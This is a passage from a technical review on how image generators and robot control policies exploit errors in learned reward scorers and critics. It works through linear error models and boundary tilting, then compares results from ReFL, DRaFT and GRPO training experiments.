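
No single noise limit is therefore safe for every generator, but a particular generator may still have one, since for a fixed a the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting values approach each other. In a real generator, a small noise change Δz moves the output by about JΔz. The optimizer tends to move the noise in directions that J stretches, because they raise the score quickly.

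Zhai and colleagues therefore penalize change in the pictures instead. Their method, MIRA, estimates how far the distribution of pictures from the optimized noise has moved from the one that the original noise gives. They compared it with DNO, including DNO's noise penalty, on 45 prompts for animals:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Preferred to the original by GPT-4o | Drift from ordinary pictures |
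|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.37 | n/a | n/a |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42% | 0.281 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% | 0.063 |

DNO raised the score by 3.7 points without making its pictures more likely to win, so it exploited the scorer even though every parameter was frozen. With only 45 prompts, its 42% win rate isn't clearly below half, so the judgements don't establish that the pictures got worse. People preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons, but in only 56% on SDXL, a larger generator, with a different scorer as the target.

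MIRA raised the aesthetic score by less than a tenth as much as DNO did. Its advantage may therefore come largely from optimizing less, and a fairer test would stop DNO when it reached MIRA's score. Zhai and colleagues note that, when they optimized for darkness, stopping early would also have kept pictures closer to their prompts but would have given a lower reward.

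## When a higher score is an error and when it is an improvement

An evaluator without errors can also have a steep gradient. If a picture's quality depends on thousands of pixels, an optimizer that improves each one slightly will raise the score and the quality equally quickly. Budgets, gradient norms and reachable dimensions affect how fast the score rises, but whether that rise is exploitation depends on how far the reward gradient points away from real improvement. Larger outputs therefore speed up exploitation only if the part of the score increase that reflects no real improvement grows with output size.

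### A linear evaluator fitted to noisy labels

Suppose that true quality is linear in the output's n numbers, with weights w. Developers collect N outputs whose numbers are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each output has a label, which equals its true quality plus random noise with variance σ². The developers fit the evaluator by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimize the total squared difference between scores and labels. The result is w + e, where e is the error that the noise causes. If N is greater than n + 1, its expected squared length is

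‖e‖² = σ²n / (N − n − 1).

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) has a short proof. Let X be the matrix with one row for each of the N outputs. For a given X, the error e is Gaussian with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over Gaussian outputs is the identity matrix divided by N − n − 1, and adding up its n diagonal entries gives the formula. When n is much smaller than N, the error in each of the n weights hardly depends on n, so the total grows roughly in proportion to n.

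Now let an optimizer move the output a distance ρ along the learned weights. The score rises by ρ‖w + e‖, while true quality rises by ρw · (w + e)/‖w + e‖. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the gain that is real. Since w · e averages zero, this is about

real share ≈ ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² + ‖e‖²).

The table uses 10,000 labels, true weights of length 1 and noise of variance 1. The gains are for a move of length 1.

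| Inputs (n) | Expected ‖e‖² | Rise in score | Rise in true quality | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0006 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 17 | 0.0017 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 9.01 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

When the number of inputs grows from 6 to 5,000, the score rises only 41% faster, but the false part of the rise becomes more than 1,000 times as large. With 9,000 inputs, the learned gradient is three times as steep as the true one, and following it improves quality a third as fast as following the true gradient would.

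The cause is the ratio of dimensions to data, γ = n/N. When n and N are both large, ‖e‖² is close to σ²γ/(1 − γ), the form given in *Optimistic Rates* (2021). With unit weights and noise, the real share is then 1 − n/N. A million labels would raise it to 99.5% for the evaluator with 5,000 inputs. An evaluator with 6 inputs and only 13 labels would have an expected squared error of 1, the same as the evaluator with 5,000 inputs and 10,000 labels.

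Replacing least squares with another fitting method would not help much unless the new method used extra information about w. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that no method has a smaller worst-case prediction error than least squares if the true weights could be anything. That error is at least σ²n/(N − n + 1) for any distribution of inputs, so Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case.

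These figures use a Euclidean budget. Under a per-coordinate budget, the real share is the same if the entries of w and e behave like independent Gaussian numbers, but the total gain also grows with √n. Going from 6 to 5,000 inputs then makes the false gain about 34,000 times as large. The larger total movement accounts for a factor of 29, and having too few labels per dimension accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 1,200.

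This model is limited because its real share is the same at every distance, so true quality keeps rising as long as the score does, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the peak with a small set of possible outputs and an evaluator that overrates some rare, bad ones. As optimization gets stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 as the rare outputs take over. Restricting the optimizer to a narrow family of policies avoids most of this damage, leaving a true reward of 0.60. But with a second evaluator, whose largest error is the same size but falls on an output that was already common, the same restriction leaves a true reward of about 0.04. Limiting how far the policy can move therefore protects much better against distant errors than against nearby ones.

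### Scorers built on pretrained features

Image scorers differ from the least-squares model in ways that both help and hurt. Each comparison determines a linear scorer's weights in at most one direction. If the scorer took CLIP's 150,528 raw values as input, ImageReward's 137,000 comparisons would leave at least 13,528 directions undetermined, and the formula for ‖e‖² would not apply.

Pretraining supplies the missing information, at least for ordinary pictures. The simplest scorers keep CLIP's image encoder frozen and train one layer on its output, which usually has 512 or 768 numbers. With 768 numbers and 137,000 labels, the model gives a real share of 99.4%.

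That figure would be relevant if the optimizer could move the 768 features directly. It moves pixels instead, and their effect on the score passes through the encoder. If A is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and u is the fitted layer's weights, then

g = Aᵀu.

More labels make u more accurate, but they don't change A while the encoder is frozen. If the encoder responds to patterns that people can't see, the reward gradient includes those patterns no matter how many labels the developers collect.

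CLIP clearly responds to these noise-like patterns. Salvatore and colleagues used gradient ascent to raise the similarity of noise images from about 0.25 to 0.6. A matching photograph scores only 0.05 more than the original noise, so the patterns added about seven times as much as the presence of the right object usually adds. These were CLIP's own similarity scores, and a preference scorer might use the features differently, but it would receive the same features.

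In the linear model, every label improves the estimate of every weight, so once N is much larger than n, ten times as many labels remove about nine-tenths of the squared error. Aouad and colleagues' model instead assumes that labels don't help with new answers, so the same increase barely raises the limit on real gain. With 137,000 comparisons, that limit stops rising at a KL of about 12.5 even if every answer suits every prompt, although the evaluator's score can keep rising. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. A pretrained scorer probably falls between the two models, closer to the linear one for ordinary pictures and closer to theirs for strange ones.

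### Adversarial examples in two dimensions

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the linear explanation itself. They argue that the scores of ordinary pictures also grow as pictures get larger, so the change in score that an attack causes need not grow relative to those scores.

To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The larger images had 51 times as many pixels. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a Euclidean change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is almost the same change per pixel.

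Ordinary neural networks, unlike the linear classifier, became easier to fool when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged photographs. The linear classifier probably avoided this by spreading each original weight over the new pixels, which the networks did not do. The objection also depends on what the extra pixels contain. If they repeat existing content, ordinary scores and the attack's effect both grow in proportion to n. If they are independent, ordinary scores vary only in proportion to √n, so the attack gains an advantage.

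Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. Following its gradient from a black image turns the right half grey and then white, which produces a genuine member of the other class. The gradient is spread over 5,000 of the 10,000 inputs, so small changes add up as the linear explanation describes, but the whole increase in score is a real improvement. This matches the least-squares formula, in which the error is zero when there is no label noise.

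In the follow-up, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show that two dimensions are enough for the opposite result. Each image depends on two numbers, a and b, but the data vary along only one line in that space. Suppose, for example, that true quality equals a, and b is zero in every training image. The evaluator

r = a + b tan θ

is then correct on all the training data for any angle θ below 90°. Its weights are tilted away from the true direction by θ, and no test on similar data can reveal the tilt.

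An optimizer that can change b will find the error in the weights, which is tan θ. When it follows the gradient, the share of the gain that is real is therefore 1/(1 + tan²θ), or cos²θ. At θ = 80°, that is 3%.

The corresponding classifier labels an image positive if r is above zero. Tanay and Griffin reflect an image across the classifier's boundary. The classifier assigns the reflection to the other class with equal confidence. Without tilt, the reflection of the image a = 1, b = 0 is a = −1, b = 0, which truly belongs to the other class. With a tilt of 80°, the reflection is a = 0.94, b = −0.34, so a, which determines the true class, has hardly changed.

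Petersen and Zech prove a version for any number of dimensions. If all the data lie on a line, a linear classifier can classify every example correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to each one, as long as its weights point mostly away from the line.

The problem remains when data vary at least a little in every direction, as real data usually do. In another calculation, Tanay and Griffin give the data a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, then increase the boundary's tilt toward the second from 9° to 81°. Only 0.2% of the classifications change. If quality depends only on the first direction, the share of an optimizer's gain that is real improvement falls from 98% to 2%.

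### How noise tilts an evaluator

Least squares produces this kind of tilt without any help from an attacker. The earlier formula assumed that the outputs vary equally in every direction. In the more general version in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, the weight along a direction with variance v has an expected squared error of

σ² / (v(N − n − 1)).

The error grows as v shrinks, but it has little effect on the scores of ordinary outputs because those outputs vary little in that direction. The evaluator's average prediction error doesn't depend on v.

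If an evaluator has 6 inputs and 10,000 labels, and one input has a variance of 1/10,000, the expected squared error of the weights rises from 0.0006 to about 1, as high as with 5,000 ordinary inputs. The prediction error on ordinary outputs stays at 0.0006. Because nearly all of the error in the weights comes from one weight, some evaluators fitted this way would be fairly safe and others much worse than average. As Mourtada points out, if an input never varies, the data can't determine its weight, which matters as soon as a new example falls outside the region the data cover.

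Tanay and Griffin tested the effect of label noise on black-and-white images by replacing 5% of them with pure noise, so that no classifier could correctly learn every label. A classifier with regularization, a penalty on large weights, did not fit most of the corrupted images and tilted by about 3°. Without regularization, the classifier fitted every training image and tilted by 87°. The changes that fooled this classifier were barely visible and looked like random noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

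On MNIST, weakening the regularization increased the tilt from about 4° to 83°, and accuracy was best at an intermediate setting. Li and colleagues found a related effect when they trained ten shallow classifiers on CIFAR-10, removed the training images that all ten got wrong, and trained a deeper network on the rest. That network resisted adversarial examples better than networks trained on the full set or a random subset, but was slightly less accurate on unaltered images. Removing doubtful comparisons might help reward models in the same way, though hard examples are not always mislabelled.

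Regularization works less well when it acts on features instead of pixels. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST data so that every direction had equal variance, then chose the regularization that gave the best accuracy. Test error was only 1.5%, but a change of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could alter a label. The rescaling had magnified directions in which the digits hardly varied, so a small weight on a rescaled feature became an enormous weight on the original pixels. Scorers that put a regularized layer on top of CLIP could have the same problem, since small weights on CLIP's features do not guarantee a small gradient with respect to the pixels.

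The evidence that overfitting causes the tilt is weaker for neural networks. Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small network for recognising digits. The copy with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 was harder to fool than the copy with 0.0001 and had a lower test error (1.2% versus 1.6%). They acknowledge that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

### Why more pixels can still matter

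High dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, as the two-dimensional example and the black-and-white images respectively show. It can still make them more likely, because large pictures have many more directions in which the data hardly vary. Haldar and colleagues estimated that MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, vary in only 13 to 38 independent ways near a given digit, depending on the estimation method. Their estimates for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per picture, range from 9 to 32.

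Small tilts in many directions add up. If an evaluator is correct on all the data but tilts by 1° in each of 10,000 directions that the data do not cover, each error is tan 1°, or 0.017, times the length of the true weights. Together the errors are 1.75 times that length, so the total tilt is 60° and only a quarter of the gain is real. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but here it applies only to the errors.

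Haldar and colleagues' simulations fit this reply. They placed clusters with 100 intrinsic dimensions in spaces with more and more dimensions, trained networks to classify them, and attacked the networks without restricting the direction. As the space grew, less of the attack lay in the directions in which the data varied. When they held the space at 2,000 dimensions and increased the number that carried information, the networks became more robust.

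The useful number is how many directions the optimizer can reach but the training data barely cover. Extra pixels usually raise this number because neighbouring pixels are so similar. An extra motor on a robot may not raise it if the robot tries different commands for that motor during training.

### Invisible changes to images and real changes to actions

Let g* be the gradient of true quality. For a small move δ, the false part of the gain is

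(g − g*) · δ.

If nobody can see the difference δ makes to a picture, δ can't change people's judgement of the picture, so g* · δ is zero and any increase in score is an error. Attacks on classifiers rely on the same fact.

When a change is visible, the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain is real, because stronger colours may improve a dull photograph and ruin a portrait. For a scorer trained with the Bradley–Terry model, we can measure the real gain by asking people to choose between the old and new versions. If training raises a picture's score by 2, about 88% of people should prefer the new version. If only 60% do, the improvement is worth about 0.4 on the same scale, and the other 1.6 points are error. For an invisible change, people would split evenly and the whole 2 points would be error.

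Actions have no equivalent of an invisible change. A slightly different torque moves the robot slightly differently and usually changes its reward. The effect may be close to zero, for instance when a motor pushes against a joint already at its limit, but nobody can assume this without checking. A critic's error can do harm even when the action has few dimensions.

A critic's higher score should be checked against the reward the new action actually earns. Suppose a critic predicts that changing the action in one state will raise the total future reward from 100 to 105. If the old action actually earns 100 and the new one earns 103, the critic has overestimated the gain by 2 points. If the new one earns 98, the critic has overestimated the gain by 7 points and the policy has become worse. In a simulator, a researcher can measure the actual gain by returning to the same state, trying each action,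 letting the policy continue from there, and averaging the total reward over many runs. The predicted and measured gains are in the same units, so the researcher can subtract one from the other to find the error.

The same false gain in score can therefore have different consequences. A generator that adds an invisible pattern to its pictures has exploited the scorer, but the pictures look as good as before. The damage comes when further training makes visible changes or when developers trust the inflated score. A robot policy that follows an error in its critic changes the robot's actions immediately and may lose reward at the first step.

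Policies have an advantage because they can test their actions. DDPG adds random noise to the action while it collects data, so every motor command varies around the policy's current choice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true gradient's length and the label noise are both 1 as before, a linear critic with 6 action inputs and 10,000 labels would have an expected squared weight error of 0.06. About 94% of the gain would then be real. In practice, a critic has to learn a different gradient for each state, with far fewer examples of each. Its labels also include its own estimates of future reward, so some of its errors can persist however much data it gets.

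## What happens when image generators are trained on reward gradients

The linear explanation describes attacks that spread a faint pattern over all of a picture's pixels and leave it looking much as it did before. When developers train a generator on a scorer's gradient, the pictures usually go wrong in obvious ways, such as garish colours or the same style for every prompt. The look of an exploit is therefore evidence about its cause, because a few large changes can raise a score without many small ones adding up.

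Much of this research uses either ReFL (reward feedback learning), introduced in 2023 with the ImageReward scorer, or DRaFT, which followed later that year. Clark and colleagues show that both are versions of one algorithm and differ mainly in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through.

### From the score back to the weights

The generator starts from a latent of pure noise and removes the noise over 50 steps. Write z_t for the latent with t steps to go, and ε_θ for the network's prediction of the noise in it. From any step, the software can jump straight to an estimate of the finished latent,

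ẑ = (z_t − σ_t ε_θ) / α_t,

where α_t and σ_t are fixed numbers for how much picture and how much noise z_t contains. The estimate is blurry early on and nearly exact at the end.

One ReFL update works like this:

1. The generator denoises as usual until it reaches a step t, which the software picks at random from the last 20.
2. The software treats z_t as a constant, so that no gradient can flow back past it, and computes ẑ.
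3. The decoder turns ẑ into a picture, and the scorer rates it.
4. Backpropagation gives the reward gradient g at the pixels. It then gives Dᵀg at the latent, where D holds the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latent.
5. The last stretch of backpropagation gives the gradient for the generator's weights, and the optimizer takes a small step along it:

∂r/∂θ = −(σ_t/α_t) (∂ε_θ/∂θ)ᵀ Dᵀ g

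DRaFT always finishes the picture before scoring it. The full version carries the gradient back through all 50 steps, and DRaFT-K through only the last K. DRaFT-1 uses the formula above with t = 1, so it is ReFL without the random choice of step. DRaFT-LV repeatedly adds fresh noise to the finished latent and removes it to get a steadier gradient. It learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1. The scorer and the decoder stay frozen in all versions.

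Reward gradients work better when they are backpropagated through only the last few sampling steps than through all of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.270 on HPSv2 before training. After 10,000 updates, training with the full gradient raised this to 0.303, while DRaFT-5, which uses the last five steps, reached 0.350 and DRaFT-1, which uses only the last step, reached 0.347. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded over long chains and, beyond about 30 steps, were nearly perpendicular to the DRaFT-1 gradient.

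This complicates the first-order arithmetic. DRaFT-1 computes its gradient through the last step alone, but the generator then uses the new weights at every step, and they had to act for at least 10 to 20 steps to change a picture substantially. Let J be the picture's full response to the weights, and J₁ its response through the last step. A training step of size η changes the score by about

η (Jᵀg) · (J₁ᵀg).

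Unlike η‖Jᵀg‖₂², this can be negative no matter how small the step is. The scores still rose, but the gain formulas for an optimizer that follows the exact gradient don't describe how.

### Rapid gains and near-identical pictures

The early experiments used 45 prompts, each naming a common animal, and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method. DDPO needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach an average of 7.4. DRaFT was more than 200 times faster, so it would need about 250 to reach the same score.

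The pictures improved at first. Then the generator collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring images.

The aesthetic predictor scores each picture separately and does not take the prompt as input, so the score does not reward variety. If one picture scores higher than all others, the generator maximizes its average score by producing that picture every time. This would be true even if the predictor measured beauty perfectly, so small errors adding up over many pixels are not needed to explain it.

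Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by switching off a random share of the aesthetic predictor's units during training. Even with 95% of them off, the generator lost its diversity. This is expected because, in a linear network, switching off units at random doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. They also added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered aesthetic scores and made the images overly stylized.

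HPSv2 takes the prompt into account, and its scores give a better idea of how much of the gain was real. Eight existing generators, from the early GLIDE to the much larger SDXL, scored between 0.236 and 0.279. DRaFT-LV raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score from 0.270 to 0.354, an increase nearly twice the gap between the worst and best of the eight. The pictures probably did not improve by that much.

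Most of the gain from optimizing HPSv2 directly was probably specific to that scorer. When DRaFT-1 optimized PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose only to 0.288, less than a quarter of that gain, even though the two scorers share a base network and both try to predict human preference. The prompts also affected the results. Some fine-tuned generators drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

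Clark and colleagues compared three ways to limit such overfitting: stopping early, penalizing KL divergence, and shrinking the trained LoRA correction by a constant factor. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore, shrinking the correction worked best. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, because they computed it only at the last denoising step, although the LoRA correction acts at all 50.

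### Turning a mouse into a "cat"

Clark and colleagues prompted an image generator for a mouse, a bear and a dog, and rewarded pictures that the ResNet-50 classifier labelled "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on plainly visible cat-like textures.

An invisible solution almost certainly existed, since attackers who edit pixels directly can fool ResNet-50 with changes too small to notice. Training may not have found it because the generator can only change pixels through its weights and decoder. Another possible explanation is that the reward keeps rising as the classifier becomes more confident, even after the label has changed, and does not penalize visible changes. In that case, training may have produced faint changes before obvious ones, and images from the first few updates would show whether it did.

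A generator trained through a frozen decoder can still produce noise-like detail when the gradient pushes toward it. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures that JPEG compression reproduces badly. When training went too far, the generator produced strong high-frequency texture, meaning rapid variation from one pixel to the next, and an octopus with more than eight arms. The result isn't an adversarial example, because the reward was a fixed formula that directly favors such texture.

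Clark and colleagues attribute the cat textures to a known bias in image classifiers, which rely more on texture than on shape. If so, the classifier responded to a real feature of cats that appeared in the wrong place, which is a different fault from a large sum of meaningless weights.

### Noise from ReFL and DRaFT

The result that best matches the linear explanation comes from *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024). Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 on the ImageReward scorer with 1.5 million prompts, using their own policy-gradient method and several earlier methods. Two of the earlier methods, ReFL and DRaFT, often produced over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise.

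ReFL raised the average ImageReward score from 0.17 to 1.29, far above any other method, but people ranked its pictures fourth out of five methods. RAFT, which retrains a generator on its own best pictures and had failed to converge, ranked last.

Noise of this kind covers much of the picture and varies from pixel to pixel, as the linear explanation predicts. But people could see it, so the individual changes were not tiny. The noise also has two other possible explanations. Clark and colleagues' generators generally produced more detailed images when trained on human-preference scorers, and the noise may be an excess of that detail. It may also arise because ReFL and DRaFT-1 train on the final denoising steps, when the layout is nearly settled and most of what can still change is fine detail.

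*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng et al., 2026) makes a related argument about policy-gradient training. It divides denoising into a chaotic early stage, a middle stage in which the content takes shape, and a late stage in which further optimization mainly exaggerates details. Its method applies the preference reward only in the middle stage, and in the late stage it penalizes distance from the picture the original generator would have made.

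Scaling the LoRA correction by a factor between 0 and 1 moves the generator smoothly between its original and trained behaviour. This makes it easy to test whether the noise is an accumulation of small changes. If the linear explanation holds, a tenth of the correction should yield roughly a tenth of the score gain while the picture still looks the same. If the gain comes from visible style, the score should hardly move until the style appears.

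### The same faults without reward gradients

Most recent work on exploitation uses reinforcement learning, which learns from scores alone, so its results show which faults occur even when the optimizer doesn't receive g.

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of discrete codes instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps. With HPS as the reward, it produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and other measures of quality collapsed shortly after step 1,200. With an object detector as the reward, it produced simpler scenes with the objects in the middle. Under every reward they tried, including a combination of the two, some pictures had duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets or objects that ran into each other, and one showed a human body with a bear's head.

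These faults persist partly because scorers penalize them so little. On Hong and colleagues' 202 test pairs, the accuracy of eight existing scorers ranged from 39% to 68%, with a tie counting as half right. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs. Such a scorer fails to respond to a fault that matters, so the generator can drift into that fault without lowering its score. This is a different problem from a scorer being too sensitive to meaningless patterns.

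When Hong and colleagues added a scorer designed to detect such faults, the pictures became more realistic. The original Janus-Pro had a realism score of 0.36 on WISE, a benchmark for image generation. Training on HPS alone raised the score to 0.45, even though it also introduced the faults, and adding the new scorer raised it to 0.58.

Liang and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning, found that the results depended on the type of reward. Human-preference scorers led to recurring styles, colours and layouts. Generators trained on GenEval, which automatically checks whether an image has the right objects in the right number, colour and position, often left out the background. Adding HPS, a human-preference scorer, as a second reward brought the background back, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training.

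Noise also appears without reward gradients. *GARDO* used unrestrained GRPO, a policy-gradient method, to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in its pictures. Text accuracy rose from 58% to 93% in 600 steps, but the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. On a GenEval task, they also had ripples beside sharp edges. The text reader's score doesn't depend on the quality of the rest of the picture, so noise there doesn't lower it.

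GRPO itself can add to the problem. It generates a group of pictures for each prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the group's standard deviation. If the scores are almost identical, this turns a meaningless difference into a strong training signal. After training on text, the model scored 8.11 on HPSv3, a newer preference scorer, with the division and 8.32 without it. The original model had scored 9.70.

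In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for this type of generator. Human raters found the new pictures more attractive than the original model's but lower in image quality. Mao and colleagues also noticed that existing scorers gave low scores to many good reference pictures. So when the generator's average score passes that of the reference pictures, they retrain the scorer to distinguish generated pictures from reference ones.

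### Sorting the exploits by appearance

An exploit that fits the linear explanation should consist of small changes spread over most of the picture, each meaningless to a person. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) reports another case from ReFL, in which long training runs against a scorer that reads the latent directly inserted objects that didn't belong or made the style drift.

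| What appears | Where | Uses reward gradients? | Fit with the linear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine noise and excess detail | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Partial: widespread but visible |
| Noise, ripples and blurred backgrounds | *GARDO* | No | Partial, and the reward ignores them |
| Cat textures on other animals | Clark and colleagues | Yes | Weak: visible and recognisable |
| Saturated colours | Hong and colleagues; Mao and colleagues | No | Poor: widespread but large |
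| One image or style for many prompts | Clark and colleagues; Liang and colleagues | Both | Poor: whole content changes |
| Missing backgrounds | Liang and colleagues | No | Poor: whole regions change |
| Duplicated limbs, merged objects | Hong and colleagues | No | Poor: local and large |
| Inserted objects, drifting style | Liu and colleagues | Yes | Poor: large changes in content |

Saturated colour affects nearly every pixel. If the entries of g had independent random signs, an overall shift towards red would match them no better than random noise does. For the CLIP picture, the shift would typically change the score 388 times less than moving every value in its own best direction. A colour shift can raise the score efficiently only if it matches the signs of many entries of g, which means the scorer has a broad bias towards that colour. People who like vivid pictures could easily have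 put such a bias into the training data.

The grid-like patterns that appeared early in the CoRe video experiment are closer to what the linear explanation predicts, since they repeat across the frame. But they were also visible, and the blur that came before them removed fine detail instead of adding it.

Small changes may also contribute. Researchers tend to publish striking pictures, and the studies in the table identify faults mostly by eye, so a faint pattern that added half a point to the score would not show up. The pictures do show that visible, large-scale changes account for most of the damage that people complain about.

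### How the damage develops

If accumulation over pixels drove exploitation, the clearest signs should come early, while the generator is still close to its starting point. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimized CLIP similarity alone and tracked three other scorers during training, HPS and two they call ICT and HP.

| Change from the original generator | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
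|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the target) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Nearly half of the gain in CLIP similarity came before either preference scorer had fallen by 0.1%. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP similarity hardly rose, while HP lost more than three percentage points. Exploitation here seems to happen late in training, at least as far as other scorers can detect it. Exploitation that inflated all four scores at once would not show up in these figures, but that is unlikely because neither HPS nor HP rose.

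The gain is also modest. CLIP similarity started at 0.29, so a 7.27% rise adds about 0.02. When Salvatore and colleagues let an optimizer change pixels freely, starting from noise, CLIP similarity rose from about 0.25 to 0.6, far more than 400 updates to a generator achieved. DRaFT's rise of 0.084 on HPSv2 suggests that longer training might close some of the gap, but the generator clearly makes the scorer's weaknesses harder to reach.

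Ba and colleagues give two explanations for exploitation. The first is that weak scorers are easier to exploit. They measure a scorer's strength by how often it predicts human choices on two datasets. CLIP was right 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%. The second is that the highest score a good picture can reach varies by prompt, while the usual training loss, a constant minus the score, sets the same target for every prompt. The constant doesn't affect training, because its derivative is zero. But they are right that training keeps pushing up the score for prompts whose pictures are already about as good as they can get.

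Because averages can hide this, Ba and colleagues counted how many individual pictures improved on every scorer at once. With their method, which sets a separate target for each prompt, 48% improved on two scorers and 17% on all four.

### Separating gradient access from output size

According to Hong and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues suspected that ReFL and DRaFT are easier to exploit because they use the scorer's gradient directly. In the 2024 experiment, DRaFT and the policy-gradient method ended with similar ImageReward scores, 0.82 and 0.85, but people ranked the policy-gradient pictures first and DRaFT's third. The average aesthetic score rose from 5.78 to 5.92 with the policy gradient and fell to 5.65 with DRaFT.

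At roughly equal scores, the method with access to the reward's gradients did more harm. But the policy-gradient method also kept training on ordinary pictures and captions to prevent over-optimization, which could account for much of its advantage.

Gradient access didn't always reduce the number of training steps either. In this experiment, DRaFT converged in about 4,000 steps and the policy gradient in about 1,000, though DRaFT took 8.4 hours and the policy gradient 12.1. The 200-fold speed-up of 2023 was measured on 45 simple prompts with a different scorer, and in scored pictures instead of steps.

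Yan and colleagues show how much outcomes can vary even among methods that don't use gradients. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then compared the pictures on 12 other measures. The table gives some of the results. Drift is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the distributions of two sets of pictures, and variety is the average perceptual difference between pictures.

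| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | Drift | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.92 | n/a | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.90 | 95 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.79 | 63 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.68 | 101 | 0.517 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 5.97 | 21.56 | 1.00 | 49 | 0.653 |

The generator, scorer and number of pixels were the same in every row, but one training method reduced the variety of the pictures by a fifth and another didn't reduce it at all. Differences this large could easily hide an effect of output dimension in any comparison between studies that used different training methods.

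The results also bear on Liang and colleagues' disputed finding that a KL penalty mainly delays exploitation. At the same aesthetic score, DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, drifted less than DDPO and kept more variety. But its ImageReward score was lower, so the penalty may have preserved the look of the original pictures without making them better.

*GARDO* applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain pictures, about 10% of each batch. To measure uncertainty, it ranks each picture within its batch on the target reward and on two other scorers, then subtracts the average of the other two ranks from the first. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the target but only 30% on the others gets an uncertainty of 0.65. After 600 steps of training on text, accuracy was 92%, almost as high as without any penalty, and the HPSv3 score was 9.75, slightly above the original model's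 9.70. Applying an ordinary penalty to every picture gave 86% accuracy and an HPSv3 score of 9.89.

This success suggests that the serious errors in this task are concentrated in a minority of pictures on which scorers disagree. The linear explanation instead implies that there should be a steep gradient, made of many small entries, around almost any picture. But scorers that share a weakness would not disagree, so the method could miss an exploit that works on all of them.

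None of these experiments changed the resolution, the latent size or the number of video frames while keeping the scorer fixed. The closest is a 2026 experiment by Liu, Yang and colleagues, which compares scorers whose inputs differ in size. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ReFL for 150 steps, once against their latent scorer and once against HPSv3, which reads the decoded picture. The latent has one-twelfth as many numbers as the picture. The score climbed faster on the latent scorer, whereas it should have climbed faster on HPSv3 if input size alone determined the speed. PickScore, which they did not use in training, rose along with the latent score.

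That isn't a fair test of output dimension, because the two scorers have different architectures and scales, and the gradient from HPSv3 also has to pass through the decoder. PickScore rose too, so at least part of the faster gain was probably real improvement. A fair test would train one scorer architecture on the same comparisons at several input sizes, and use a generator whose images match each size without being shrunk.

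## What happens when control policies are trained through learned critics

Researchers compared critics' predictions with the rewards that policies actually earned and found that a policy can exploit a critic through as few as three output numbers. The critics' errors were much larger on robots with dozens of motors, though those robots also differ from the small ones in other ways.

### How a critic copies its own errors

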